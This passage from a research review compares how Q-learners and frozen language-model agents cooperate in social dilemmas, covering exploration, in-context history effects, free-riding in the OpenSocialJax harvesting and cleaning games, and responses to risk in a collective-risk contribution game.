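A second experiment by Danassis and colleagues gives some evidence about coordination. Every agent could see a counter that cycled through as many values as there were agents and carried no information about the fish. With the counter, groups of 32 lasted all 500 steps. Groups of 64 still failed at this stock level, but at 90 per cent they lasted 500 steps with the counter, up from 53 without it. In a group of four, the agents used the counter to take turns, with two fishing while the other two mostly rested.

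The payoffs were the same with and without the counter, so the payoffs alone don't make collapse inevitable. But the counter changed what the agents could observe, which is usually considered part of the game, so the result isn't purely about learning.

Learners can also cooperate more than their incentives justify. Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, studied five Q-learners without memory in a public goods game where a player who contributes 1 gets 0.9 back, and so always loses 0.1 by contributing. The agents still contributed up to 85 per cent of the time when the learning rate was high and the discount factor low. The other four players' choices can change an agent's payoff by as much as 3.6, which makes a difference of 0.1 hard to detect. Raising the return to 1.1, which made contributing profitable, produced similar levels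 of cooperation.

The return needed for cooperation also depends on the learning rule. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes work in which Q-learners cooperated at a substantially lower M/n than players who imitated one another.

### Which results need learning

The clearest incentive effect is that each agent bears less of the harm from overuse as more agents share a resource. Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, derive a similar result in a model without learning, where the resource level at equilibrium falls as more populations share it, though under some conditions it never runs out. The group size at which collapse occurs is less general. Willis and colleagues found that it was between four and five agents, but for one map and one algorithm.

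Crowding and the relief from removing harvesters are also incentive effects. The three phases, by contrast, depend on agents starting out unskilled and improving over hundreds of episodes. An agent that understood the rules could skip naïvety and tragedy and use the beam in its first episode. But understanding the rules may not be enough to avoid depletion, since none of the language models that Guo and colleagues tested in OpenSocialJax fully resolved its version of the harvesting dilemma.

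An agent gains an advantage by learning first only if the agents are competing to learn and the map rewards whichever one does so first. Exclusion can also occur without this competition. When only one agent had the beam, its advantage came from an ability the others lacked, and a similar inequality could arise among frozen agents with different abilities.

Group size affects learning mainly by making each agent's rewards noisier and coordination harder to discover. A frozen agent whose prompt states the return on a contribution doesn't have to estimate it from those rewards. It could in principle notice the loss of 0.1 that had little effect on Mintz and Fu's learners, and contribute less than they did.

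## What a frozen language model can learn within its context

A language agent with frozen weights can behave differently in round ten than in round one, because its prompt by then contains nine rounds of history. If this in-context adaptation affects cooperation the way learning does among Q-learners, the transfer argument is wrong to assume that learning effects arise only when play changes an agent's weights.

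### Estimates and text

| | Q-learner | Frozen language agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | One estimate for each situation and action | Text, such as past moves, payoffs and notes |
| Weight of new evidence | Set by the learning rate α | Depends on the wording, the amount of history shown and the model's earlier training |
| Source of varied actions | Random moves at a rate set by ε | Random choice of words, and deliberate tests |
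| Do the other players change too? | Yes, if they also learn | Yes, if their prompts also gain history |

A Q-value records only how much reward to expect from an action. Text can also hold reasons, descriptions of the other players and ideas that the agent hasn't tried yet. This makes some learning effects less likely in language agents. The cycles that Goll and colleagues found, for example, arose because each Q-learner's estimate for its less-used action was often out of date. A language agent whose prompt shows that its partner has started cooperating can reconsider both actions at once.

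In a Q-learner, old rewards fade at a fixed rate. Leaving aside the value of later states, a reward from k updates ago has a weight of α(1 − α)^k in the current estimate, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, the newest reward has a weight of 10 per cent and one from ten updates earlier about 3.5 per cent. A past round stays in a language model's prompt in full until the program removes it, and then it has no direct effect. No setting fixes how strongly the round influences the model while it is there, so a single betrayal in round three could change all later play or none of it.

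If every player is a language agent with a growing prompt, each agent's environment is non-stationary because the others adapt, even if no agent's weights change. This non-stationarity may have different consequences than it does among Q-learners.

### Random words and deliberate exploration

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely words. This randomness is different from exploration. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists the randomness as part of how a model generates text, and exploration as part of how an algorithm collects data in a multi-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know.

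An ε-greedy Q-learner with ε = 0.1 and two actions takes the action it rates lower in 5 per cent of rounds, however large the difference. Random variation in a language model's wording doesn't guarantee such exploration, because the model can word its reasoning differently in a hundred replies and choose the same action in all of them. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which tests a way to make language models explore more, notes that these models also sometimes produce malformed replies, whereas standard bandit algorithms pick an option directly.

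Efficient exploration also takes account of how little the player knows about each option. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method gives every option the score

average payoff + C √(ln t / n),

where t is the total number of tries so far, n is the number of tries of that option and C is a constant. Suppose one option has averaged 0.5 over 100 tries and another paid 0.4 on its only try. With C = 0.5, their scores are about 0.61 and 1.47, so UCB tries the second option again. A greedy player, which always picks the highest average, would stay with the first.

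Language models often play greedily. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained two small models from the Qwen family on bandit problems to see whether training would reduce this. The trained models' average payoff matched UCB's, but they were more likely than the original models to stop exploring too soon and fail badly as a result, so a good average payoff doesn't guarantee good exploration.

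A higher temperature doesn't necessarily help much either. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) had GPT-4o guess the payoffs of five options and then choose the best option under that guess. The guesses were supposed to vary with the model's uncertainty. At a temperature of 1, the guesses often favoured the option with the most successes so far, and only higher temperatures produced the intended variety.

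The same researchers tested Reflexion, a method in which agents write advice to themselves after each attempt. In one task, an agent in a river could earn 0.005 points by swimming downstream or 1 point by swimming all the way upstream. After failing to swim upstream, the agents stopped trying and settled for the smaller reward. These experiments used GPT-4o and o1-mini, which are now old models, but they show that written notes can make an agent stop exploring as well as help it learn.

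Mao and Perrault found a similar problem in a control experiment. To record which actions fail in a cooking game, they had a program choose actions at random, and from the log they derived 36 rules about when an action is pointless. To check the decision to use random actions, they also ran a frozen language model in place of the program. This cost about 400 times as much and yielded two rules, because the model repeated a narrow routine and never picked up a dish or delivered a soup.

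### The pull of a label

Unlike a Q-learner, whose actions are only numbered, a language model reads the names of its actions. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) measured how much those names matter. They gave three models a choice of three options that paid 75, 50 or 25 points on average. In some runs the options had meaningless labels such as "f4tjo5". In others they were labelled "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either correctly or with the top and bottom labels swapped.

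The table shows each model's regret in the version that explicitly described the task as a bandit problem. Regret is the reward lost by not always choosing the best option, scaled from 0 (always choosing the best) to 1 (always choosing the worst). UCB, which ignores labels, scored 0.15.

| Model | Meaningless labels | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
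| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Each option's payoff was fixed in these runs, so a model could have found the best option by trying each one once. With swapped labels, Qwen and OLMo mostly kept choosing the option called "Highest", although it had the lowest payoff. Gemini was much harder to mislead. Each result comes from ten runs.

The models also explored much more when all the rewards were negative, even though the differences between the options were the same. Austin and colleagues attribute this to an expectation about normal rewards that the models learned in training. A Q-learner with optimistic starting estimates behaves similarly, because any reward below its estimate makes it more likely to try something else. Subtracting 100 from every payoff in a social dilemma might therefore make a language model try more moves without changing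 the incentives.

Labels may also explain why the small model in Mao and Perrault's version of Clean Up kept firing its cleaning beam. The action's name contained the word "clean", the prompt described a dirty river, and the model chose that action even when no waste was in view. Training the model on the same individual actions raised the share of cleaning actions from 95.8 to 98.4 per cent. Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens only the actions an agent tries, so a model that never turns can't learn the value of turning.

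A label such as "cooperate" could likewise affect play for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Liu and colleagues call the moves in their Prisoner's Dilemma Option A and Option B, which avoids that word. But letters aren't entirely neutral either, and Mao and Perrault shuffled the ones in their menus because models strongly favoured A.

### Language models in Melting Pot

Clean Up and Commons Harvest are in Melting Pot, a widely used collection of multi-agent games. Researchers often let language models play them with higher-level commands instead of the basic controls. According to Mao and Perrault, Mosquera and colleagues (2025) gave frozen GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents commands such as going to a given spot, staying put, exploring and immobilising another agent.

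In Mao and Perrault's own tests, a menu of whole behaviours raised a frozen team of seven from no apples to about 77 per episode in Commons Harvest, but the team still ate none in Clean Up. Eating an apple brings an immediate reward, whereas in Clean Up some agents must first do unrewarded work, which they didn't choose even with the menu.

The Commons Harvest score, however, is a poor measure of restraint. After training, the team ate only modestly more apples, about 96, but its patches survived substantially better. A frozen team could collect a respectable number of apples while destroying the patches that produced them.

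Researchers can test whether frozen agents adapt to one another only by letting them play repeatedly in the same world and keep what they learn. OpenSocialJax, published in October 2026, does this and is the closest available test of whether learning effects can occur without weight updates.

### Five trials with hidden rules

Guo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and five open-weight models. They ran each model in teams of five copies. Each agent is told in its prompt that only the apples or points it collects itself count towards its score. Agents can't communicate, and they see what another agent does only when it is in view.

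In the cleaning game, OpenCleanup, agents have to discover how to clean. Waste comes in five colours and three shades, and dark waste has to become medium and then light before an agent can clear it. An agent makes a tool by visiting two tool stations in order. Only seven of the 16 possible combinations do anything, and agents have to find out which by trying them on the waste.

In the orchard game, OpenHarvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine how many points it is worth and how quickly a new one grows in its place. The agents have to discover these values too, but the prompt tells them that a patch won't recover during the trial once all its apples are eaten.

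An episode consists of five trials with the same map and hidden rules. Each model played three episodes of each game, so every average covers only three combinations of map and rules, and small differences between models mean little. A trend that nearly all the models share is more convincing, although they all faced the same three combinations.

In the cleaning game, agents made nearly all their tool discoveries in the first two trials. They did explore here, probably because the prompt explained that they had to test combinations. In the first trial, every model except the smallest spent between 22 and 33 per cent of its steps on these tests. In later trials, six of the eight models spent 4 per cent or less. Claude Opus 5.5 teams took an average of 157 steps to eat their first apple in the first trial and 47 in later trials.

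Fewer agents then did most of the cleaning. Guo and colleagues measure this by the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste cleared. The number is 5 if all five agents clean equally, and 2.5 if one agent does 60 per cent of the cleaning and the other four do 10 per cent each. It fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, whose agents were still learning to make the tools.

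A lower number can mean free-riding, but it can also mean that a team is dividing the work, in which case total cleaning should stay about the same. Between the second and fifth trials, total cleaning stayed high for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4, and their returns held steady or rose. For GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, total cleaning and returns both fell, which looks much more like free-riding.

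In the orchard, every team ate the last apple before the trial ended. The GPT and open-weight teams did so early in each trial and didn't improve with experience. The Claude Opus 5.5 agents made the orchard last much longer. They did best in the second trial, but then began to exhaust it sooner again.

Knowing the rules didn't guarantee good play. By the end, both the Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol agents had learned just over three-quarters of the apples' values. Claude ate 72 per cent of its apples at their most valuable stage and earned 13.5 points per trial, while GPT-6 Sol ate 52 per cent at that stage and earned 10.2.

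### How the agents stopped cleaning

The agents' notes show how some of them came to free-ride. In the second trial of one GPT-6 Luna team, one agent cleared 49 squares of waste and ate nothing, while another ate 39 apples without entering the river. The second agent wrote that it could rely on the others to clean. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents make this mistake because they see only their own apples, so a good harvest looks like a reward for harvesting even when other agents' cleaning made it possible.

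This reasoning can fail when several agents use it. After the second trial, a GPT-6 Sol agent wrote in its notes about its teammates, "Let them clean while I harvest." That lesson worked only as long as the others behaved as they had before. By step 116 of the third trial, the agent noted that all five agents were in the orchard and no apples were in sight, and it set off to check the river.

This kind of non-stationarity also causes problems for Q-learners, but the language agent detected the change after observing the orchard once. A Q-learner with a low learning rate might have needed many poor harvests before its estimated value of waiting in the orchard fell far enough to change its behavior.

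Claude Opus 5.5 agents followed a similar path in the orchard game. After the first trial, one of them wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." From the third trial on, almost all of them had concluded that restraint wasn't worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". These rivals were copies of the same model, and each one that gave up restraint gave the others more reason to do so.

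Guo and colleagues also put Claude Opus 5.5 into mixed groups with four other models. In the cleaning game, Claude kept cleaning and did a growing share of the work, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. Claude's agent had identified another agent that never cleaned, but it kept clearing the waste that was ready to remove. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, though Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself.

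In the orchard, agents running the same model gave up on protecting the apples. One wrote "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." Another hit the worst offender with its beam and wrote that doing so "once or twice did not stop it". Twelve Q-learners in the original commons game needed about 1,500 episodes to start using the beam to protect their apples. This agent tried it almost immediately, but also abandoned it after very little evidence.

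The two games' incentives may explain the difference. To estimate the payoffs, Guo and colleagues instructed some GPT-6 Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about their own score. In the cleaning game, agents gained by being selfish when others cleaned (greed) but not when nobody else did (fear). An agent that cleaned alone still earned more than a selfish agent in a selfish group, because no apples grow without cleaning. In the orchard, selfish agents earned more whatever the others did.

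Guo and colleagues conclude that Claude sacrificed its own interest by cleaning, but their comparison doesn't quite establish this. They compare Claude's return in the mixed group with its return in a team of copies. They should instead compare it with what Claude would have earned in the same mixed group if it had stopped cleaning. If the river had then become too dirty for apples to grow, Claude might have earned even less.

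### A feedback loop or a reasoned response

These results have at least two possible explanations. There may be a feedback loop, in which each agent's withdrawal from cleaning changes what the others experience and leads them to withdraw too. Or each agent may have worked out separately that it benefits from free-riding, in which case it would have stopped cleaning even if the others had never changed. Two controls could help distinguish these explanations.

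- **Scripted partners.** Programs that play the same way in every trial replace four of the five agents. If the remaining agent still cleans less from trial to trial, the decline doesn't depend on the others adapting. If its cleaning holds steady, the feedback loop probably matters.
- **Erased notes.** Before the last trial, the experimenter deletes one agent's lessons and its summaries of earlier trials but keeps its record of the tools. If the agent goes back to cleaning as it did before, the change in its behaviour came from what it had carried over. If it soon free-rides again, it is responding to what it sees in the current trial.

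Guo and colleagues ran neither control. They did write a greedy program for the orchard, but they used it only as a benchmark.

The notes alone can't settle the matter, because they may describe a policy that the agent doesn't follow. One GLM-5.3-Flash agent wrote a plan to make a tool quickly and clear a particular strip of waste, then cleared none in the next trial. Still, the GPT-6 Sol agent's experience suggests that the feedback loop is real in at least some teams, since the other agents' behaviour changed and its lesson stopped working. Reasoning about free-riders may well drive the loop, so both explanations could be true.

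### Lessons from the wrong games

An experiment in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) comes close to erasing an agent's notes. Four different models played ten rounds of a public goods game together. In each round, each player had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. After seeing the contributions, players could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player.

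Some groups first played up to three shorter games of three rounds each: a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a four-player version, and the public goods game without punishment. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the players' later prompts. Control groups played the same games but received generic advice instead of the lessons, such as to consider the options carefully.

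| Earlier games | Lessons in the prompt | Average payoff in the final game |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 211.7 |
| Public goods only | Strategic | 199.0 |
| All three, in random order | Strategic | 182.0 |
| All three, in order | Strategic | 153.6 |
| All three, in order | Generic | 251.1 |

The full set of lessons lowered payoffs by 27.4 per cent compared with having played no earlier games. The content of the strategic lessons must have caused the fall, because the lessons were apparently all that the players carried from one game to the next, and generic lessons did no harm.

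Madmoun and Lahlou call the cause "learned pessimism". Defecting is a reasonable policy in three-round games, but the players applied it to a longer game where cooperation had better prospects. A DeepSeek player, for example, cited the earlier lessons in the first round and concluded that "preemptive defection from Round 1 is the dominant strategy". Madmoun and Lahlou found such pessimism in 62 per cent of the reasoning they examined from the group given strategic lessons, and in less than 5 per cent from the group given generic advice.

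Pessimism about contributions can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had contributed or punished, each player would have finished with 200 tokens. The players with the full set of lessons averaged 153.6, so punishment must have reduced their totals by at least 46 tokens each on average. In another group, one player treated punishing the lowest contributor as a lesson to follow, even though that contributor had given only slightly less than the others. The lessons may have caused harm partly by encouraging this kind of punishment.

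This result may not fully apply to OpenSocialJax, because a different model wrote the lessons and they came from different games, whereas OpenSocialJax agents write their own notes about a world they will see again. The groups with generic advice also did better than those with no earlier games, although they had learned nothing useful. Even a bland sentence in the prompt may affect play, so an experimenter who erases notes should probably test more than one replacement text.

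### When more history means less cooperation

Liu and colleagues tested how cooperation changes with the number of past rounds shown in the prompt, keeping the models and payoffs the same. Seven models played four repeated games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the prompt showed more past rounds. In the other ten, it stayed at 95 per cent or above.

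The largest fall in the Prisoner's Dilemma was for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B.

| Past rounds shown | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 99% | 92% | 36% | 23% | 17% | 12% | 21% |

The content of the history evidently affected cooperation more than its length did. To test whether a longer prompt simply confuses a model, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds in another two-player dilemma, the Trust Game, but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, and it recovered less when they left more of the real rounds in place.

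This shows that learning effects can occur without weight updates, if a learning effect means a change in cooperation caused by experience while the game stays the same. Particular findings about Q-learners may still not apply to language models.

In most of these experiments, for example, longer histories made language models cooperate less, although results from Q-learners would lead us to expect the opposite. Q-learners tend to cooperate more when their learning rates are low, and a longer history would resemble a lower learning rate if a model gave equal weight to every round it could see. The latest round would then count for half of the evidence in a two-round history and one-eightieth in an 80-round history.

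A likely reason is that a single defection barely changes the value estimates of a Q-learner with a low learning rate, but stays in a language model's long prompt for many rounds. A shorter history seems to make the agent more forgiving because the defection drops out sooner. Experiments that paired agents with different history lengths support this. In the Trust Game, a Llama-4-Scout agent shown 80 rounds cooperated 28 percentage points less often than its partner, which was shown only two.

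The effect also depends on whether the model reasons in writing before it acts. In the game where this made the most difference, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds in view cooperated in every round when it answered without written reasoning, but in 7 per cent of rounds when it had to reason first. According to Liu and colleagues, such reasoning often lists past defections, which may make retaliation easier to justify.

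Finally, they trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. With 80 rounds of history in view, the training raised its cooperation rate from 85 to 100 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 35 to 100 per cent in the Trust Game, neither of which was in the training examples. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate. Either way, changing the weights before play altered how the model responded to its history during play, much as a different update rule would in a Q-learner.

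## How language models respond to changes in payoffs

Findings about incentives carry over to language agents only if those agents respond to payoffs. To test whether they do, an experimenter has to change the payoffs and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Huynh and colleagues did this in their October 2026 collective-risk study, which covers eleven levels of risk and 3,950 games.

### A game with a turning point

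In the game described earlier, six players with 40 units each have ten rounds to put a total of 120 units into a shared pool. If they fall short, there is a probability p that they lose everything they have kept. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

The best choice changes at p = 0.5. A player who contributes nothing can expect at least 40(1 − p) units, so reaching the target is worth contributing at most 40p. Six players would therefore contribute at most 240p in total, which reaches the target of 120 only if p is at least 0.5.

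For example, suppose the other five players contribute 20 each. A player who also contributes 20 keeps 20 for certain. A player who contributes nothing keeps 4 on average at p = 0.9 and 36 on average at p = 0.1.

Even at high risk, a group can get stuck contributing nothing, because each player can add at most 40 units, too few to reach the target alone. Self-interest therefore doesn't guarantee contributions when the risk is above the turning point, but self-interested players shouldn't reach the target when it is below.

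This reasoning assumes that players care only about their average payoff. A very cautious player might prefer a guaranteed 20 units to a 90 per cent chance of 40. Huynh and colleagues therefore looked especially closely at two situations where neither caution nor concern for the group gives a reason to contribute. One is when the risk is zero, so players lose nothing by missing the target. The other is when the outcome is settled, because the pool has already reached 120 or can no longer reach it.

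The five models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B. The last two were versions without explicit reasoning.

### The same contribution at almost every risk

In the first design, six copies of one model played together. The table shows the average contribution per player, first with the standard prompt and then with a prompt that states a selfish goal.

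| Model | Standard, p = 0 | Standard, p = 0.1 | Standard, p = 0.9 | Goal, p = 0 | Goal, p = 0.1 | Goal, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
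| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the standard prompt, four of the five models contributed about as much at zero risk as at any other risk level. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed nothing at zero risk and about 20 units at every positive risk level, so its contributions depended on whether there was any risk but not on how large the risk was.

Excluding zero risk, average contributions above and below the turning point differed by at most 0.2 units for every model except Grok. Grok's contributions varied more and rose with risk, but the rise did not reappear when Huynh and colleagues reran the same prompt. People, however, seem to respond to the risk. In the first experiment to run this game with people, half of the groups met the target when the risk was 90 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent.

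The models wasted money in different ways. Gemini's players almost always gave 2 units a round and reached the target in all 110 games. Giving that much was ideal at high risk but wasteful at low risk. Grok's players also reached the target every time, usually by about round seven, but then put in another 13 units each on average. Across all risk levels, Gemini lost 21 per cent of the payoff available to it and Grok lost 80 per cent.

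Qwen players gave 2 units in nearly every round until the last, when 95 per cent of them gave nothing. Their groups reached the target in only two of 110 games. They would have reached it in all 110 if every player had repeated its round-nine contribution in the last round.

### What stating a goal changed

The standard prompt calls the pool a "climate account", says the group must reach its target, and never states what the player wants. It also hints twice at an equal split. Any of these details could encourage a model to contribute regardless of the payoffs.

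Removing the hints did not appreciably lower any model's average contribution. Qwen and Grok gave much more without them, and Qwen's contribution rose from about 18 units to 35. More neutral wording had little effect on most models, and four of the five still contributed about half their money or more at zero risk.

Huynh and colleagues then kept the neutral wording and told each player that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". At zero risk, Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing and Qwen gave far less, but Grok still gave nearly everything.

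The stated goal did much less to make the models adjust their contributions to the size of the risk. Claude and Gemini went back to contributing about 20 units even when the risk was only 10 per cent. Only Luna clearly contributed more when the risk was higher, giving 7.7 units at low risk and 20.1 at high risk. Its low-risk contributions were still wasted, because none of those groups reached the target.

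Qwen's contributions rose slightly with risk, but at p = 0.9 its players still gave only about 10 units each, too little to reach the target. They could expect to keep about 3 units each, less than the 4 they could have expected if nobody had contributed and far less than the 20 they would have kept by splitting the target equally.

The experiment used only one wording of the goal and had no matching instruction to maximise the group's payoff. It therefore doesn't show whether the instruction had an effect because the goal was selfish, or whether any clear goal would have had a similar effect.

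### Correct answers and unchanged play

Huynh and colleagues tested whether the models could work out which choice had the higher payoff. They reran games with the standard prompt and asked one player questions in separate calls, so that the answers never entered the game. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly.

In another question, the model had to identify which of two outcomes gave more cash on average. In the first, the player contributes 2 units every round, the group reaches the target and the player keeps 20. In the second, the player contributes nothing, the group misses the target and the player keeps 40 unless the catastrophe strikes.

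Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99 per cent of the time and Luna 84 per cent. At the low risk (p = 0.1), these models nearly always said that contributing nothing paid more, and at the high risk (p = 0.9) they mostly said the opposite. Yet the same players gave an average of 20.1 units at the low risk and 20.3 at the high risk.

Qwen answered at every risk level that contributing nothing paid more, but still contributed 18 units. Grok gave the same answer in every first round, then contributed about 30 units or more.

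The prompt required players to output only their decision, which may have discouraged written calculation. That can't fully explain the gap, because the comparison question also required a one-line answer and three models answered it well. But the question supplied the two outcomes to compare, while during play a model has to come up with the comparison itself and predict what five other players will do.

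### Partners mattered more than risk

When six copies of one model play together, a fixed habit of contributing can look the same as a good response to cooperative partners. Huynh and colleagues therefore had one model at a time play with five scripted partners, who always contributed 0 in some games and always 4 in others. In either case, the model's contributions couldn't affect the outcome, so its best response was to contribute nothing. No model did so in any of the 500 games. A model might reasonably contribute at first to find out how its partners behave, so contributions made after the outcome was settled are better evidence of a fixed habit.

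Luna stopped giving completely once the outcome was settled, and Claude and Gemini almost did. Qwen gave another 12 units on average after the target had become impossible, and 8 after the pool was safely full. Grok gave 11 and 16 in the same two situations. Arithmetic errors may account for some of this extra giving, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

Other partners contributed 2 units every round. With these partners, the best response was to give nothing when the risk was below the turning point and a total of 20 units when it was above. But no model's average contribution differed by more than 2 units between low and high risk. Qwen gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and usually nothing in the last. At p = 0.9, withholding the last contribution saved it 2 units but reduced its expected payoff from 20 units to 2.2.

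For every model except Grok, partner type explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions across the games with fixed contributors. Risk explained at most 5 per cent, even including its interaction with partner type. For a player who always made the best response, risk would have explained half.

The transfer argument suggests the reverse, that frozen agents should respond more to the stakes than to experience. But responding to a partner's moves isn't necessarily a learning effect, since a fixed strategy like tit-for-tat does it too. Stopping once the target is reached is also a sensible response to payoffs. The models' behavior apparently depended on whether their money could still make a difference, but little on how much was at stake while it could.

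Another design mixed two models in each group, in different proportions. Groups with five copies of Gemini and one of Qwen reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, although all-Gemini groups never failed. Groups with five copies of Claude and one of Qwen always succeeded, because Claude tended to contribute slightly more than its share. Models gave less when their partners were generous. With five copies of Grok, Luna gave only 10.5 units and Gemini 14.6.

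### Which models would spread

A population of agents might respond to incentives even if no single agent does, because users could adopt whichever models earn the most. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using the payoffs from their real games. In the simulation, one agent compares its earnings with another's and may adopt the other's model. The probability of adoption rises with how much more the other agent earns, and is 73 per cent when the difference is one unit.

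The result depended on population size. In a population of just one group of six, selection favoured Qwen, which tended to contribute less than its partners. Everyone in a group faces the same pool and lottery, so whoever contributes less has the higher expected payoff as long as the risk is below 1. At p = 0.9, the simulated population reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for a model picked at random.

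In a population of 30 with randomly formed groups, Gemini took over almost completely at risks of 0.5 and 0.9. The payoffs at p = 0.9 suggest why. One Qwen player among five Gemini players earned 9.5 units, slightly more than the 9.2 its partners earned, but players in all-Gemini groups earned 20. Once agents can compare themselves with members of other groups, that higher payoff outweighs Qwen's small advantage within its own group. The shift to Gemini occurred at a population of only seven or eight.

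At p = 0.1, Qwen won in both populations, although it contributed 18 units when the best contribution was zero. Copying can favour the best of the available models, but it can't produce a way of responding to risk that none of them already shows.

These rankings may not hold in other settings. They changed when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed a candidate. How often Qwen skipped the last payment also varied widely with the wording of the prompt.

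### Twenty-five models under the same payoffs

The collective-risk study tests whether a model changes its play when the payoffs change. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026) compares how 25 models play the same 38 games. Across ten cooperation games, including four Prisoner's Dilemmas and three public goods games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

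The two ends of that range aren't quite comparable. Nine of the more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against scripted opponents, whereas GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. But the difference in opponents can't explain the large differences in first moves described earlier, so models evidently can start very differently when given the same payoffs.

The models differed much less in games where the players' interests largely agree. Their coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of about 6 per cent of the mean. Differences in how well the models understand a payoff table therefore probably don't explain why some cooperate more than others. Company and model generation mattered more, which suggests that differences in training play a role.

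The last round is a cleaner test of incentives, because no one can retaliate against a defection in a known final round. The study describes three patterns of play.

| Pattern | Example | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps cooperating | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Cooperates, then defects at the end | Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Defects throughout | GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

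Gemini 3 Pro's drop in cooperation is what one would expect from a player that cooperates to avoid punishment. GPT-4.1's cooperation fell similarly, from 47 per cent to 1.5 per cent. GPT-5 Nano's play is consistent with full backward induction, but a model that always defects for some other reason would play the same way.

Claude's cooperation rate notably did not change in the final round. The study suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, though it also notes that Claude may simply not apply backward induction. The 57 per cent cooperation rate in that round depends heavily on the opponents and probably reflects ordinary reciprocity. Over the whole game, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after an opponent cooperated and less than 5 per cent of the time after a defection, and many of its scripted opponents defected often.

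A drop in the last round isn't always a response to payoffs either. Qwen's final move in the collective-risk game cost the player most of its expected earnings, though it looks like the same kind of calculation. In the games among its own copies, Qwen skipped the payment about as often when the pool needed it as when the others' usual contributions would have been enough, so it seems to have reacted to the round number.

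### Separating greed from fear

The four Prisoner's Dilemmas in the 25-model study have payoffs that differ in ways that could show whether greed or fear matters. Three share R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 but set T at 5, 6 or 7, so greed (T − R) rises from 2 to 4 while fear (P − S) stays at 1. The fourth has T = 4 and P = 2, which lowers greed to 1 and raises fear to 2 at the same time.

Comparing the first three games would isolate the effect of greed, but the published cooperation rates pool all ten cooperation games. The pooled rates don't show whether a larger temptation made any model defect more, or what effect the three different returns on contributions had in the public goods games.

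Another problem is that the two games with the highest temptation payoffs don't meet the condition 2R > T + S, so occasional defection in them might be part of a cooperative arrangement. With T = 7, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 points from steady cooperation. With T = 6, both plans average 3 points.

A better design would hold R at 3 and P at 1 and change only T or only S. For example, raising S from 0 to 0.5 while keeping T at 5 halves fear and leaves greed at 2. A model that cooperated more after this change would be responding to the risk of being exploited, as people seem to do.

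### The same game in different units

Some changes to the payoffs should have no effect. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoffs are penalties. Each player's penalty is 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector's penalty is 0 and the cooperator's is 10.

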